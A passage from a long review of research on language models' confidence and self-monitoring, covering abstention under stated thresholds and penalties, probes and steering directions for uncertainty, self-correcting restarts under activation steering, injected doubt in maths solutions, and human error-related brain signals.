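The steering direction has a similar problem. The low-confidence examples used to build it had a lower probability for the chosen answer (0.29, compared with 0.64) but a higher probability for abstaining (0.27, compared with 0.12). The direction might therefore represent a general tendency to abstain as well as doubt about the answer. A direction built from Phase 1 activations, when Gemma could not abstain, would have separated the two better. The researchers chose Phase 2 so that the direction came from the same setting where they applied it.

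### Telling a model the threshold

In Phase 4, the prompt told the model to privately estimate the probability that its answer was correct. It told the model to give its answer if that estimate was above a threshold T, and otherwise to choose option 5, which now meant asking a better-informed model for help. T ranged from 0% to 100% in steps of 10 percentage points.

All four models abstained more as T rose, and GPT-4o's accuracy on the questions it answered increased by about 1.1 points for every 10-point rise. The researchers again used logistic regression to find the threshold at which each model was equally likely to answer or abstain. For GPT-4o, if C is its Phase 1 confidence in percent, that threshold was approximately:

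T₅₀ = 1.80 · C − 97.6

If a model followed the instruction perfectly, the threshold at which it abstains half the time (T₅₀) would equal its confidence (C). At 80% confidence, GPT-4o should answer at any threshold below 80%, but it abstained half the time at a threshold of 46%. At 60% confidence, it abstained half the time at a threshold of only 10%. Moon notes that GPT-4o abstained on 47% of all questions at the 10% threshold.

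| Model | Weight on confidence relative to threshold | T₅₀ at 80% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.80 | 46% |
| Qwen 80B | 1.49 | 67% |
| DeepSeek 671B | 1.05 | 76% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.66 | 54% |

DeepSeek answers too readily on a question of average difficulty, where its T₅₀ rises to about 96%. It seems to follow the rule almost exactly in the last column, and Kumaran and colleagues describe it that way, but those figures leave out the equation's term for question difficulty, which amounts to assuming the hardest possible question. DeepSeek's decisions also changed very gradually with the threshold, more so than any other model's in the study.

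Gemma's result depended on the wording of the prompt. With the prompt used for the other models, Gemma abstained on less than 5% of questions until the threshold reached 80%, and the threshold had no statistically significant effect. The researchers had another model write 20 paraphrases, 13 of which produced abstention rates above 80% at the 100% threshold. The main experiment used the paraphrase with the highest rate. Gemma can therefore respond to a threshold, but selecting the prompt this way probably exaggerates how reliably it does.

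Phase 4 bears on whether a signal stays stable when the required confidence changes. Kumaran and colleagues conclude that the threshold affects the decision to abstain but leaves the underlying confidence essentially unchanged. Their main evidence is that Phase 1 confidence still predicted abstention at every threshold. But they measured Phase 1 confidence once per question, before mentioning any threshold, so the threshold couldn't have affected it. To test for stability, they would have needed to read the same signal from the activations at each threshold.

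Output confidence did change in Phase 4. For GPT-4o, raising the threshold by 20 points increased the probability of the abstention option by about 0.066, which left less probability for the four real answers. Output confidence measured with an abstention option present could therefore fall as the stakes rise, even if the model favours one real answer over the others as strongly as before.

### Which kind of confidence predicts abstention

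After Phase 1, the researchers also showed each model its own answer and asked for its verbal confidence. They compared how well verbal confidence and output confidence each separated right answers from wrong ones and predicted abstention in Phase 2.

| Model | AUROC for accuracy, output | AUROC for accuracy, verbal | Pseudo-R² for abstention, output | Pseudo-R² for abstention, verbal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
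| GPT-4o | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.153 | 0.148 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.63 | 0.53 | 0.143 | 0.175 |
| DeepSeek 671B | 0.68 | 0.56 | 0.191 | 0.147 |
| Qwen 80B | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.121 | 0.125 |

The figures in the last two columns are higher than the 0.106 for GPT-4o's confidence alone because they come from equations that also include difficulty and the other question features.

Verbal confidence was a much worse guide to accuracy than output confidence in every model, and in Gemma it was hardly better than chance. Yet it predicted abstention about as well as output confidence did, and slightly better in Gemma and Qwen. Adding either measure to an equation that already contained the other improved the prediction of abstention.

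A model's decision to abstain therefore seems to depend on more than how strongly it favours one answer. Part of what influences the decision also appears in the model's statements about itself, but that part carries little information about whether the answer is right. Anyone who wants a model to decline its wrong answers can't assume that it will use the most accurate signal available.

The researchers used a linear probe to predict both measures from Gemma's activations just before it answered. The probe explained 58% of the variation in output confidence and 39% of the variation in verbal confidence. Each prediction held up well when the researchers controlled for the other measure, which suggests that the activations contain at least two partly separate kinds of information about confidence.

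A correctness probe at the same position had an AUROC of only 0.59. After the researchers removed everything it shared with the two confidence measures, the remainder predicted abstention no better than chance (0.51). The paper suggests that models may be able to detect errors using information beyond their output probabilities, but this result is not evidence that Gemma used such information when it abstained.

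Gemma's activations also predicted abstention much better than the two confidence measures could explain. The AUROC was still 0.77 after accounting for both, and 0.75 after accounting for question difficulty and the other controls. These activations came from Phase 1, before Gemma had the option to abstain. The researchers don't know what the extra information is. It might be a form of doubt that neither measure captures, or something about a question that makes Gemma more likely to decline it for reasons unrelated to the answer.

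### A reusable direction in Llama 3.3 70B

Steering Gemma did not show whether the direction represented doubt about the answer or an inclination to abstain. *Reusable Uncertainty Representations Support Metacognitive Behavior in Llama-3.3-70B* (2026) instead identifies residual-stream directions associated with uncertainty in the answer logits while Llama 3.3 70B answers factual multiple-choice questions. It then tests whether the same directions matter when the model does other tasks.

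The directions carried over to other question sets and to two other tasks, stating confidence and deciding whether to delegate a question. Steering along them changed how often Llama delegated. The directions were also related to abstention in the model's output, although the method for finding them was based on uncertainty about answers.

The researchers also tried ablation, which removes a direction from the activations instead of adding more of it. If Llama needed these directions to delegate sensibly, removing them should have disrupted its decisions, but the effects were weaker and more selective than those of steering. The researchers conclude that the directions are sufficient to influence delegation but not uniquely necessary for it. Llama may have other ways of using its uncertainty to decide when to delegate, or it may normally rely on these directions less than the steering results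 suggest.

This is better evidence that a signal of uncertainty about answers can affect a later decision. Llama 3.1 70B was excluded from the four-phase study, but its 4% abstention rate doesn't imply that it lacked a usable uncertainty signal, since a closely related model of the same size has one. Its decisions may not have followed the signal under that prompt.

The signal here is uncertainty in the answer logits, which is close to what Yax and colleagues call consistency. Acting on it therefore wouldn't lead a model to delegate questions on which it strongly favours a wrong answer.

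### Recognizing a question with no answer and answering it anyway

In Llama 3.1 8B, the gap between an internal signal and behaviour is large. A linear probe on the model's activations can tell answerable questions from unanswerable ones with 97.4% balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on the two kinds of question). Yet the model declined to answer only 24.4% of the unanswerable ones.

The questions came from SelfAware, a public set of 2,338 answerable questions and 1,031 unanswerable ones. The unanswerable questions are about opinions, hypothetical situations or the future, or contain a contradiction. The probe read the last token of the prompt and reached its best accuracy by about layer 15 of 32, well before the model produced an answer.

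Llama declined 641 of the answerable questions, or 27%, which is slightly higher than the 24.4% it declined of the unanswerable ones. Its abstentions seem to have had almost nothing to do with whether a question was answerable, even though the probe detected this easily.

The unanswerable questions that Llama answered also scored, on average, as more "unanswerable" on the probe than the ones it declined. We would expect the opposite if the signal drove abstention. The two groups overlapped a lot, though, so the difference is small.

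Several things could make the gap look larger than it is:

- The answerable questions came from existing trivia sets, and the unanswerable ones didn't. The probe could have learned the difference in style. A question about the best way to live doesn't read like a question about a film's release date.
- A small language model decided which responses counted as abstaining, and a person checked only 15 of its decisions. Errors in these labels could partly explain the high abstention rate on answerable questions.
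- Discussing several views on a question of opinion may be a perfectly good response, even though it doesn't count as abstaining.

The experiment didn't test steering the model along the answerability direction, so it doesn't show whether that direction could influence abstention. It also concerns whether a question has an answer, which is easier to detect than whether the model's answer is right. The result is still a good reason not to infer a model's behaviour from a probe's accuracy.

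### Withdrawing an answer and betting on it

Asking a model for two decisions about the same answer is another way to check whether it acts consistently on its confidence. Cacioli (2026), in *Before You Interpret the Profile*, gave 20 models 524 test items on subjects such as learning, attention and social reasoning. After each answer, the model chose whether to keep or withdraw it, and whether to bet that it was correct.

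Sixteen of the 20 models made broadly informative choices about which answers to keep, and in 14 of these the link between keeping an answer and being right was statistically significant. But the link was weak, with an average correlation of 0.18. Claude Haiku 4.5 did comparatively well, withdrawing about 49% of its wrong answers and 17% of its right ones. The four Gemini models kept 91% to 97% of their wrong answers.

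In 32.6% of items, DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, withdrew its answer and also bet that the answer was correct. No other model did this in more than 0.6% of items.

If a wrong answer is penalized much more heavily than a lost bet, a model with 70% confidence in an answer could sensibly withdraw it and still bet on it. That can't explain DeepSeek-R1's choices, because it withdrew 94.6% of its right answers, which it had the most reason to keep, but only about 8% of its wrong ones.

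DeepSeek-R1's choices were strongly but inversely related to accuracy, although Cacioli groups it with three models whose choices carry little or no information about accuracy. Treating "withdraw" as a sign that an answer was right would give an AUROC of about 0.93. A plausible explanation is that the model, or the program that recorded its choices, swapped the two options. DeepSeek-V3.2, a related model without the same reasoning training, withdrew only 8.6% of its right answers.

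DeepSeek-R1 made both a withdrawal and a bet on 171 of 524 items (32.6%), but the paper's table of its choices contains only 248 items, all with a bet. Either the model declined to bet on the other items and the table omits them, or some of its choices are missing. If only the 248 items had complete data, the share with both would be 69%.

Even with these doubts, the experiment shows that a study of stakes could reach the wrong conclusion about a model's confidence if it recorded only one kind of decision. DeepSeek-R1's bets suggest that it was confident in its answers, but its withdrawals suggest that it wasn't.

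### Why penalties and thresholds give different results

In RiskEval, models' abstention rate stayed flat as the penalty rose, but in Phase 4 they abstained more when the prompt set a higher threshold. The results probably differ because the tasks require different steps. In RiskEval, a model has to work out the threshold λ/(1 + λ) from the penalty, estimate its chance of being right, and compare the two. In Phase 4 the prompt supplies the threshold, and in Phase 2 a general warning may be enough to make a model decline when it is unsure.

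Models could have useful confidence and be able to act on it, yet still ignore a change in the penalty if they fail to work out the threshold. Some results fit this account. Moon reports that in a case study by Kalai and colleagues, four frontier models abstained more as a stated threshold rose, although at thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9 they all still scored worse than if they had always abstained. Moon also describes an experiment by Wu and colleagues in which models made better choices when the prompt split the task into answering, estimating confidence and calculating the expected score.

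But the models in Wu and colleagues' experiment also refused more questions as the penalty grew, so some models can respond to a penalty alone. The two studies being compared also differ in other ways. Kumaran and colleagues used multiple-choice questions with abstention as a numbered option, while RiskEval asked models for their "best answer" and included several models that reason in writing. That large models fail at the calculation is still an inference, because no published experiment appears to have given the same models the same questions with only a penalty in one prompt and only a threshold in another.

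Moon tested whether stating the threshold is enough, using 12 versions of four open-weight models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The prompt instructed each model to abstain if its probability of being correct was below t. Half of the prompts also instructed the model to reply with only its answer or "I abstain". The table gives the average abstention rate on 500 short factual questions.

| | No threshold | t = 0.5 | t = 0.75 | t = 0.9 |
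|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the extra line | 4% | 24% | 20% | 19% |
| With the extra line | 54% | 93% | 91% | 92% |

The extra line had a very large effect on abstention, while raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 had almost none. Without the line, the higher threshold slightly reduced abstention. On an average of 13.5% of questions, a model declined to answer at one threshold but answered at a higher one, which would not happen if it consistently applied a stable confidence estimate.

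Abstention couldn't rise much further once it had reached 93%. But Moon also tested four other models that abstained between 38% and 66% of the time with the extra line, and the higher threshold raised their rates by at most 3.4 points.

The small models might have failed because they couldn't estimate their chance of being right. To rule this out, Moon showed them one of their own answers, stated the probability that it was correct, gave the threshold and asked whether to answer or abstain. With a stated probability of 80%, for example, a model should answer at t = 0.5 and abstain at t = 0.9. The average score was 0.037, on a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it exactly.

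These models barely responded to the threshold even when the prompt stated both the threshold and the probability, so working out the threshold isn't their main obstacle. Some of them also considered their own view of the answer, which makes their results harder to interpret, but the OLMo 3 models relied mostly on the stated probability and still hardly responded to the threshold.

Two larger models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, did much better on this test, scoring 0.46 and 0.31. But when they had to decide whether to abstain on their own answers without a stated probability, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 increased abstention by only about 3 points. They could partly apply the rule when given both the probability and the threshold, but they didn't apply it to their own uncertainty.

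The best-supported part of the explanation is that permission and encouragement to abstain can matter more than the exact threshold. In Moon's experiment, models abstained 55% of the time when told to say "I don't know" if they didn't know the answer, with no threshold stated. They abstained only 20% of the time when told only to abstain below a threshold of 0.75. Encouragement could explain much of the abstention in Phase 2, where the prompt strongly encouraged caution. It doesn't fully explain the RiskEval results, because abstention there stayed low even when the prompt said that abstaining was sometimes better.

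Moon also trained OLMo 3 7B to follow thresholds. With training examples at only 0.5 and 0.9, the model answered 17% of questions at a threshold of 0.3 but 31% at the stricter 0.5. With examples at four thresholds, it answered fewer questions as the threshold rose: 64% at 0.3, 27% at 0.5 and 5% at 0.75. It also almost never answered a question at one threshold if it had declined that question at a lower one. So a small model can learn to adjust how often it abstains based on a stated threshold.

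The version trained on two thresholds also gives the closest comparison between stating a threshold and stating a penalty. It answered 1% of questions when the prompt stated a threshold of 0.75. A penalty of 3 points implies the same threshold, but when the prompt stated only a penalty of 1, 3 or 4 points, the model answered 32% to 42% of questions, and it did not answer fewer as the penalty rose.

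We would expect this difference if the model couldn't convert a penalty into a threshold, but the unfamiliar wording of the penalty prompts could also have caused it. The model had been trained only on the threshold wording, and it was sensitive to irrelevant instructions. Adding "Keep your reply to a few words." before the question raised the share of questions it answered at a threshold of 0.75 from 1% to more than 90%, although that line changes neither the threshold nor the penalty.

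## More self-checking without better answers

A model that doubts its answer can decline to give it, or it can recheck its work and try again. Instructions, training and inserted expressions of doubt can all make models recheck and retry more often. But in the experiments below, the extra attempts either succeed about as often as the model's spontaneous ones, or they correct wrong answers but also make some right ones wrong.

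None of these experiments on language models varied the stakes. Psychologists have varied them in experiments with people and found that the brain responds more strongly to mistakes when more is at stake, even when people make no fewer mistakes.

### Costly errors in people

Hajcak, Moser and colleagues (2005) studied the error-related negativity (ERN) in *On the ERN and the significance of errors*. The ERN is a brain response, a brief negative swing in voltage that scalp electrodes pick up about 50 milliseconds after a person makes a mistake.

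Twenty students saw rows of five arrowheads and pressed a button to show which way the middle one pointed. In half of the rows, the other four pointed the opposite way. Before each row, a cue showed whether a correct response was worth 5 or 100 points, and the researchers had told the students that points would become money. (In fact, everyone received $5.)

The ERN was larger after 100-point errors than after 5-point errors, and 17 of the 20 students showed this pattern at the central electrode. Correct responses produced a smaller swing, which was about the same at both values. Accuracy was 93.0% on 5-point trials and 93.7% on 100-point trials, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. Reaction times hardly differed either.

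Higher stakes therefore widened the gap in the ERN between errors and correct responses, which probably made the signal better at separating the two. But the researchers compared averages over many trials, which don't show how well the signal ranks individual responses.

The larger signal may still have been useful even though accuracy didn't rise. The ERN comes after the mistaken button press, so it can't prevent that error and could only help on later trials. Because the cues came in random order, a 100-point error was equally likely to come before a 5-point trial or a 100-point trial, and any benefit would have been spread over both. A better test would compare accuracy after 100-point errors with accuracy after 5-point errors.

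In a second experiment, the ERN was larger when someone was evaluating the students' performance than in a control condition, again with no clear difference in behaviour. So in people, being evaluated can have the same effect as higher stakes. Hajcak and colleagues also cite a study in which an anti-anxiety drug made the ERN smaller without affecting performance. In earlier work by Pailing and Segalowitz, however, the effect of raising the stakes depended on personality and didn't appear in all participants.

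In a 2018 study in *Science Advances*, Maël Lebreton and colleagues asked people to make a simple judgment about visual contrast and then rate their confidence. In most versions of the task, the money people could gain or lose depended on how accurate their confidence rating was. The NZ Herald reported that incentives made people better at telling their right answers from their wrong ones, but that possible gains made them more overconfident and possible losses made them less so.

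The money therefore changed both discrimination and the level of confidence. The level changed according to whether people stood to gain or lose, which has no bearing on whether an answer is right. Since people were already overconfident, the prospect of a loss could improve their calibration even if they were no better at telling which answers were wrong. *Deciphering the effects of incentive motivation on probabilistic judgments*, which covers four more perceptual experiments, likewise found that incentives consistently biased people's reports.

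In *Motivational signals disrupt metacognitive signals in the human ventromedial prefrontal cortex*, Hoven, Brunner and colleagues adapted Lebreton's task for a brain scanner and focused on a frontal region where activity correlates with both incentives and confidence. Activity there is hard to interpret by itself, because it could rise when the person is more certain or when more money is available.

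Hoven and colleagues showed each person the incentive after they had chosen an answer but before they rated their confidence. The incentive therefore couldn't affect accuracy, as it can in most experiments on stakes, so any change in confidence had to come from something other than better answers.

These studies show that stakes can change a person's error signals or confidence without changing accuracy. They aren't evidence that language models work the same way, since a voltage on the scalp and a direction in a model's activations could both respond to errors for different reasons.

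### When checking counts as monitoring

Restarts and expressions of doubt are easy to count, but a count doesn't show that a system is monitoring its work. Extra checking should be considered monitoring only if errors trigger it more often than right answers of similar difficulty do. A program that re-examined every tenth answer wouldn't be monitoring its work, because it would choose each answer regardless of whether it was right.

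Suppose a model gives 100 answers, 20 of them wrong, and checks half of the wrong answers and a tenth of the right ones. These are the same rates as the better check in the earlier example about when checking is worthwhile. The table compares this case with two ways a warning might increase checking.

| | Wrong answers checked | Right answers checked | Share of checks that find an error |
|---|---|---|---|
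| Before the warning | 10 of 20 | 8 of 80 | 56% |
| After: lower bar for checking | 18 of 20 | 40 of 80 | 31% |
| After: checks unrelated to errors | 14 of 20 | 56 of 80 | 20% |

If the warning only lowers the model's threshold for checking, the model still distinguishes its errors from its right answers as well as it did before. Counting checked errors as hits and checked right answers as false alarms gives a d′ of 1.28 both with and without the warning. With the warning, the model also checks higher-confidence answers, which may be sensible if errors have become more serious.

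In the last row, d′ is 0, which means the model's monitoring no longer distinguishes wrong answers from right ones. The model catches 14 errors, up from 10 before the warning, only because it checks more answers of both kinds. The number of errors caught is therefore a misleading measure of monitoring on its own.

A model can also catch an error without fixing it, so an experiment needs to report how often a check leads to a better answer. A model may detect an error just by reading the text it has already written. That is still monitoring, but it isn't evidence of an internal signal that goes beyond the text.

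### Restarts in a derailed model

Llama 3.3 70B sometimes stops partway through an off-topic answer, writes something like "wait, that's not right", and returns to the question. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) provoked this behaviour by asking the model how to do everyday tasks, such as organizing a closet or adding fractions, while steering it with an unrelated feature from a sparse autoencoder, which they added to its activations at every token.

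In one example, the researchers asked Llama how to calculate probability while steering it towards a feature for body positions. Llama began by writing about standing, sitting and lying, then wrote that it had made a mistake and gave a reasonable explanation of probability. Another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, scored the first attempt 0 out of 100 and the second 75. These scores measure how well an attempt addresses the question and avoids the unrelated topic, not its factual accuracy.

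The researchers set the steering strength for each feature so that first attempts would score about 30 on average. Llama restarted in 7.4% of 4,877 steered responses. Its final attempt scored higher than its first in 3.8% of the responses, or about half of those with restarts. The four smaller models restarted in at most 1.2% of responses.

The five models produced no restarts in 7,892 responses without steering. Llama's restarts occurred only when something was interfering with its answers, so they meet the definition of monitoring in a broad sense. But this monitoring was weak, since Llama explicitly restarted in fewer than one in ten steered responses. It may have recovered in some of the others without an explicit restart, which the scoring method couldn't detect.

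#### Features linked to self-correction

To look for an internal source of the restarts, the researchers compared Llama's activations on matching questions and answers with its activations on the same questions with the answers shuffled. They found 26 features that seemed to respond to whether an answer fitted its question, and set all 26 to zero during steering.

| | Restarted | Restarted and improved |
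|---|---|---|
| Steering only | 7.4% | 3.8% |
| Steering, 26 features removed | 5.5% | 2.8% |
| Steering, 26 random features removed | 7.9% | 4.2% |

Removing the 26 features reduced restarts by a quarter, while removing random features that were active about as often did not. First attempts scored about the same with and without the 26 features, so removing them didn't simply make the answers worse. The features contribute to restarts, but three quarters of the restarts still happened without them.

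The result is less certain on new questions. The paper reports a reduction of 30% to 45% on 20 questions that the researchers hadn't used to find the features. But with all 26 features removed, the share of responses that restarted and improved fell from 5.0% to 3.8%, a reduction of 24%. Each condition had about 240 responses, so this was a drop from 12 responses to 9.

It's also unclear what the features represent. About half were clearly more active on mismatched answers, while the rest showed little difference or were less active. Their automatically generated labels include hesitation markers, but also document formatting and the acknowledgments sections of academic papers. The researchers therefore avoid calling the features error detectors.

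In responses where Llama corrected itself, the features were 4.4 times as active during the off-topic part as in responses that were correct from the start. That comparison can't show that the features trigger the correction, because they might be just as active in off-topic responses that Llama never corrects. A better test would compare off-topic responses that Llama corrected with ones it didn't.

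#### Reading the mistake on the page

A simpler explanation is that Llama restarts in response to its own off-topic text. To test this, the researchers took the first 500 to 2,000 characters of steered answers and had Llama continue them with the steering off. It restarted in 7.0% to 13.5% of cases, and about 95% of those restarts improved the answer. With steering active throughout, it restarted on the same questions in only 2% to 3% of cases, and about half of those restarts helped.

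The visible text alone can therefore trigger a restart, so a separate internal alarm isn't needed to explain one. The big difference in success suggests that Llama could often answer properly if the interference stopped.

McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues put more weight on what happens after a restart. When they gave the steered model some on-topic text to continue, its continuation scored 30.4 on a separate relevance scale, compared with 8.7 when it started without any. Text that Llama wrote after correcting itself scored 54.5. They conclude that recent on-topic text explains only about half of Llama's recovery, and that an internal mechanism might explain some of the rest.

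This comparison probably exaggerates the unexplained half. It used 447 episodes of the phenomenon, which the paper defines as a restart followed by a higher score. If the episodes were chosen by that definition, the text after each correction was already known to score higher, while the continuations used for comparison were not selected by score.

### More restarts from an instruction or from training

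Prompting Llama to stop and get back on track if it noticed itself going off-topic raised restarts from 7.4% to 31.7% of responses.

| | No instruction | Self-monitoring instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Restarted and improved | 3.8% | 14.8% |
| Restarted without improving | 3.6% | 16.9% |
| Share of restarts that improved | 51% | 47% |

With the instruction, almost four times as many responses ended better than they began. But restarts were no more likely to succeed, and those that achieved nothing increased by about as much as successful ones. Judging the model by how often it visibly corrected itself would therefore greatly overestimate the gain.

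Even the restarts that counted as successful only had to meet a low standard. A response counted as improved if its last attempt scored higher than its first. First attempts that lead to a restart are usually poor, and when one scores 0, later attempts can't score lower.

The result also doesn't show that the instruction made Llama better at noticing errors. The control without steering didn't include the instruction, so it's unclear how often the instruction would make Llama interrupt a good answer. The researchers say the instruction may only have made phrases like "wait" more likely.

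Training had a similar effect in Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to write answers that go off-topic, followed by an admission of the mistake and a new attempt. They trained Llama only on the text from the admission onwards, so that it wouldn't learn to go off-topic. The share of self-correction examples in the training data ranged from 10% to 90%.

The more of these examples the training data contained, the more often the model restarted under steering, but the share of restarts that improved the answer stayed flat. The model had learned to use the language of self-correction without getting better at correcting itself. Similarly, the steering by Li and colleagues described earlier removed hedging from an answer without correcting it.

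The researchers tried only one training method and did not steer the model during training. Llama 3.3 70B corrected itself successfully far more often once steering stopped, so steering may have limited the smaller model too. A model that restarts because of an ordinary mistake would not face that interference, so the flat success rate might not apply to it.

### Doubt inserted into a solution

*Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor* (Theron, 2026) examines ordinary mistakes in mathematics. Four open-weight models with 7 to 15 billion parameters solved school and competition problems step by step. After each step, they gave one percentage for their confidence in that step and another for their confidence that everything so far was right.

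Theron kept only the problems that a model solved some of the time, so that every error was one the model could have avoided. Claude Opus 5.5 then found the first wrong step in each failed solution, without seeing the confidence figures. Its choice matched Theron's in 28 of the 30 solutions he checked by hand. The final set had 2,017 solutions with an error.

#### What the models reported when they went wrong

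At the first wrong step, the models were on average 95.1% to 99.9% confident that the solution was still on track. Their confidence fell by 10 points or more at 1.6% of errors in Qwen 2.5 7B, 0.8% in Mistral 7B and none in Phi-4. In Llama 3.1 8B, it fell that much at 8.7% of errors, compared with 4.1% of correct steps at the same stage of the same problems.

Llama's stated confidence therefore carried a little information about errors, but too little to be useful. Among steps at the same position in a solution, stated confidence had an AUROC between 0.50 and 0.56 in all four models. Without controlling for position, its AUROC was no higher than 0.60 in any model. Lowering confidence with every step, regardless of the mathematics, would have predicted errors better, with an AUROC of 0.69 to 0.74.

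Theron tested only stated confidence. The models' activations or token probabilities might have changed at the wrong step even though the percentages did not.

#### What happened when Theron supplied the doubt

Next, Theron cut solutions off just after the first error, replaced both percentages with 95% or 10%, and let the model continue. He did the same with error-free solutions cut off at similar points. In the version shown below, the prompt also told the model to re-examine its earlier steps if its confidence was below 50%. The arrows go from the result with a 95% tag to the result with a 10% tag.

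| Model | Right in the end, after an error | Right in the end, after sound steps |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 23.0% → 38.0% | 89.8% → 84.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 16.6% → 32.5% | 76.2% → 53.4% |
| Mistral 7B | 6.9% → 9.4% | 69.3% → 58.3% |
| Phi-4 | 3.5% → 38.5% | 90.3% → 81.2% |

The inserted doubt helped every model recover from errors, but none recovered more than 40% of the time. It also led every model to spoil some solutions that had been going well, though this effect wasn't statistically significant for Phi-4, whose results come from only 25 problems with errors. The pattern was the same without the instruction to re-examine, but the gains were smaller in every model except Mistral.

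Theron measured backtracking by searching for words such as "wait", "mistake" and "recalculate". A check of 100 matches found that 94 were genuine.

| Model | 95% tag, after an error | 95% tag, after sound steps | 10% tag, after an error | 10% tag, after sound steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 6.7% | 4.5% or less | 46.7% | 42.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49.1% | 4.5% or less | 92.3% | 91.7% |
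| Mistral 7B | 4.2% | 4.5% or less | 29.5% | 23.7% |
| Phi-4 | 17.0% | 4.5% or less | 83.5% | 83.5% |

With the 10% tag, the models backtracked almost as often on sound solutions as on faulty ones. They were responding to the number in the tag, and hardly any of the extra checking was monitoring as defined above.

Llama's figures with the 95% tag are more surprising. It backtracked after about half of the errors but after fewer than one in twenty sound steps, so its checking was quite selective even though the text expressed near-certainty. Inserting doubt removed that selectivity. Llama may have backtracked only once an error caused a later problem, for example when a wrong number led to an impossible result. Even so, its backtracking provided information about errors that was almost entirely absent from its stated confidence.

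#### Where doubt pays for itself

Inserting low-confidence tags helps only if enough of them follow errors. Suppose someone inserts 100 tags into Llama's solutions, half after errors and half after sound steps. At the rates above, about 8 more of the faulty solutions would end in a right answer, but about 11 more of the sound ones would end in a wrong answer, leaving fewer right answers overall.

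If G is the gain in accuracy after errors and L is the loss after sound steps, the tags break even when the share that lands on errors is:

break-even share = L / (G + L)

For Llama, this is 22.8 / (15.9 + 22.8), or about 59%. It is about 81% for Mistral, 28% for Qwen and 21% for Phi-4. A rather poor error detector could therefore be useful with Qwen or Phi-4, but not with Mistral.

Raising the stakes doesn't change these figures. Correcting a wrong answer gains as many points as spoiling a right one loses, so a higher penalty scales both equally. This assumes that the model always answers and that backtracking isn't penalized. If a safety warning made a model doubt every step equally, it would be no more useful at λ = 100 than at λ = 1.

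### A signal that appears after the answer

The best evidence that models can detect and repair their own errors comes from a different procedure. Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, had Gemma 3 27B answer 7,227 trivia questions and state its confidence. They then showed it each answer, asked whether the answer was correct, and asked for a second answer.

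Accuracy rose from 75.5% on the first answers to 79.2% on the second, with no outside feedback and no written reasoning. Gemma always gave its most probable answer, so random sampling can't explain the gain.

Gemma's checking also meets the definition of monitoring. It rejected about 32% of its wrong answers and only 2% of its right ones. Roughly five in six of the answers it rejected were wrong, but it still endorsed 68% of its wrong answers.

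#### Why a second judgment could differ from the first

The researchers explain this with a distinction from neuroscience. In a first-order system, the signal that selects an answer also supplies the confidence in it. That confidence can be low, but the signal can't rate another answer higher, because the system has already selected the one with the highest rating. A second-order system makes a partly separate assessment after the answer is complete. Similarly, a person who can't recall a name may guess and immediately recognize that the guess is wrong.

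They looked for this second assessment at the newline token just after the answer. This position can attend to the question and the whole answer, but not to the request for verification, which comes later, so Gemma makes any assessment there without being asked to check.

Among wrong answers, the answer's token probabilities did not predict which ones Gemma would reject (AUROC 0.48). Its stated confidence was a better predictor (0.74), and a probe on the activations at the newline was the best (0.96). So by the time Gemma had finished an answer, its activations indicated whether it would accept or reject that answer.

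The 0.96 measures how well the probe predicted Gemma's verdict on an answer, not whether the answer was right. A probe that predicted the verdict perfectly would miss the same 68% of errors that Gemma missed. Stated confidence predicted whether the first answers were correct with an AUROC of 0.74, and token probabilities did so with 0.76, so the richer signal isn't known to be a much better guide to accuracy.

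Interventions suggest that Gemma uses the signal. When the researchers replaced the answer's tokens with uninformative averages, Gemma almost lost its ability to detect errors (d′ fell from 1.17 to 0.09). Restoring only the newline's activation at one layer brought d′ back to 0.89. Removing that activation from an otherwise normal run had no effect, apparently because the answer's last token carries the same information.

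These results complicate the account by Teplica and colleagues, in which confidence is mainly a by-product of recalling the answer. If stated confidence were only a by-product of recall, we wouldn't expect it to predict Gemma's verdicts on wrong answers so much better than token probabilities do.

#### Predicting which errors the model can fix

Gemma changed 97% of the wrong answers it had rejected and 27% of the wrong answers it had endorsed. In both cases, about a third of the changed answers were right. Rejecting a wrong answer made Gemma much more likely to try again but had little effect on whether the new answer was right. Llama's restarts showed the same pattern.

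The newline signal did contain some information about whether a second attempt would succeed. Among 856 wrong answers that Gemma changed, the probe predicted which new answers would be right with an AUROC of 0.61. A combination of stated confidence, answer probabilities and the strength of the verdict scored 0.48, about chance. This is the paper's most interesting claim, because a model with such a signal could reserve its second attempts for errors it can repair, though an AUROC of 0.61 is a modest basis for doing so.

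The AUROC was higher in other tests, at 0.77 in Qwen 2.5 7B and 0.81 to 0.86 when Gemma judged wrong answers that the researchers supplied. The Gemma result may partly reflect ordinary knowledge. Correcting someone else's mistake is much like answering the question for the first time, so a probe could do well by detecting which questions Gemma can answer. For Gemma's own errors, the newline signal still improved the prediction after the researchers added a separate estimate of whether it had the knowledge to answer correctly.

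#### The same model in two procedures

Qwen 2.5 7B was tested in both this study and Theron's, with very different results. It detected errors in its finished trivia answers about as well as Gemma did, with a d′ of 1.63. While solving mathematics problems, its stated confidence was barely related to its errors, with an AUROC of 0.54 among steps at the same position.

The failure in mathematics therefore can't mean that Qwen has no ability to monitor its work. It may be worse at judging a step of reasoning than a fact, or worse at judging work in progress than a finished answer. Asking for a percentage may also hide doubts that a yes-or-no question brings out. Theron suggests showing a model its own partial solution in a fresh prompt and asking for its confidence, which would help to separate these explanations.

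Researchers could also add stakes to the trivia procedure by stating the penalty after the answer, as Hoven and colleagues did with incentives for people. The activation at the newline would then be the same at every penalty, because the penalty comes later in the text. If Gemma rejected more answers at λ = 10 than at λ = 1, the change would have to come from later processing, such as a stricter threshold.

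Stricter self-checking would make sense for Gemma, since only about 82% of the answers it endorsed were right, well below the 91% needed to justify answering at λ = 10. The test would be whether the additional rejections were mainly of errors it had previously endorsed or of right and wrong answers alike.
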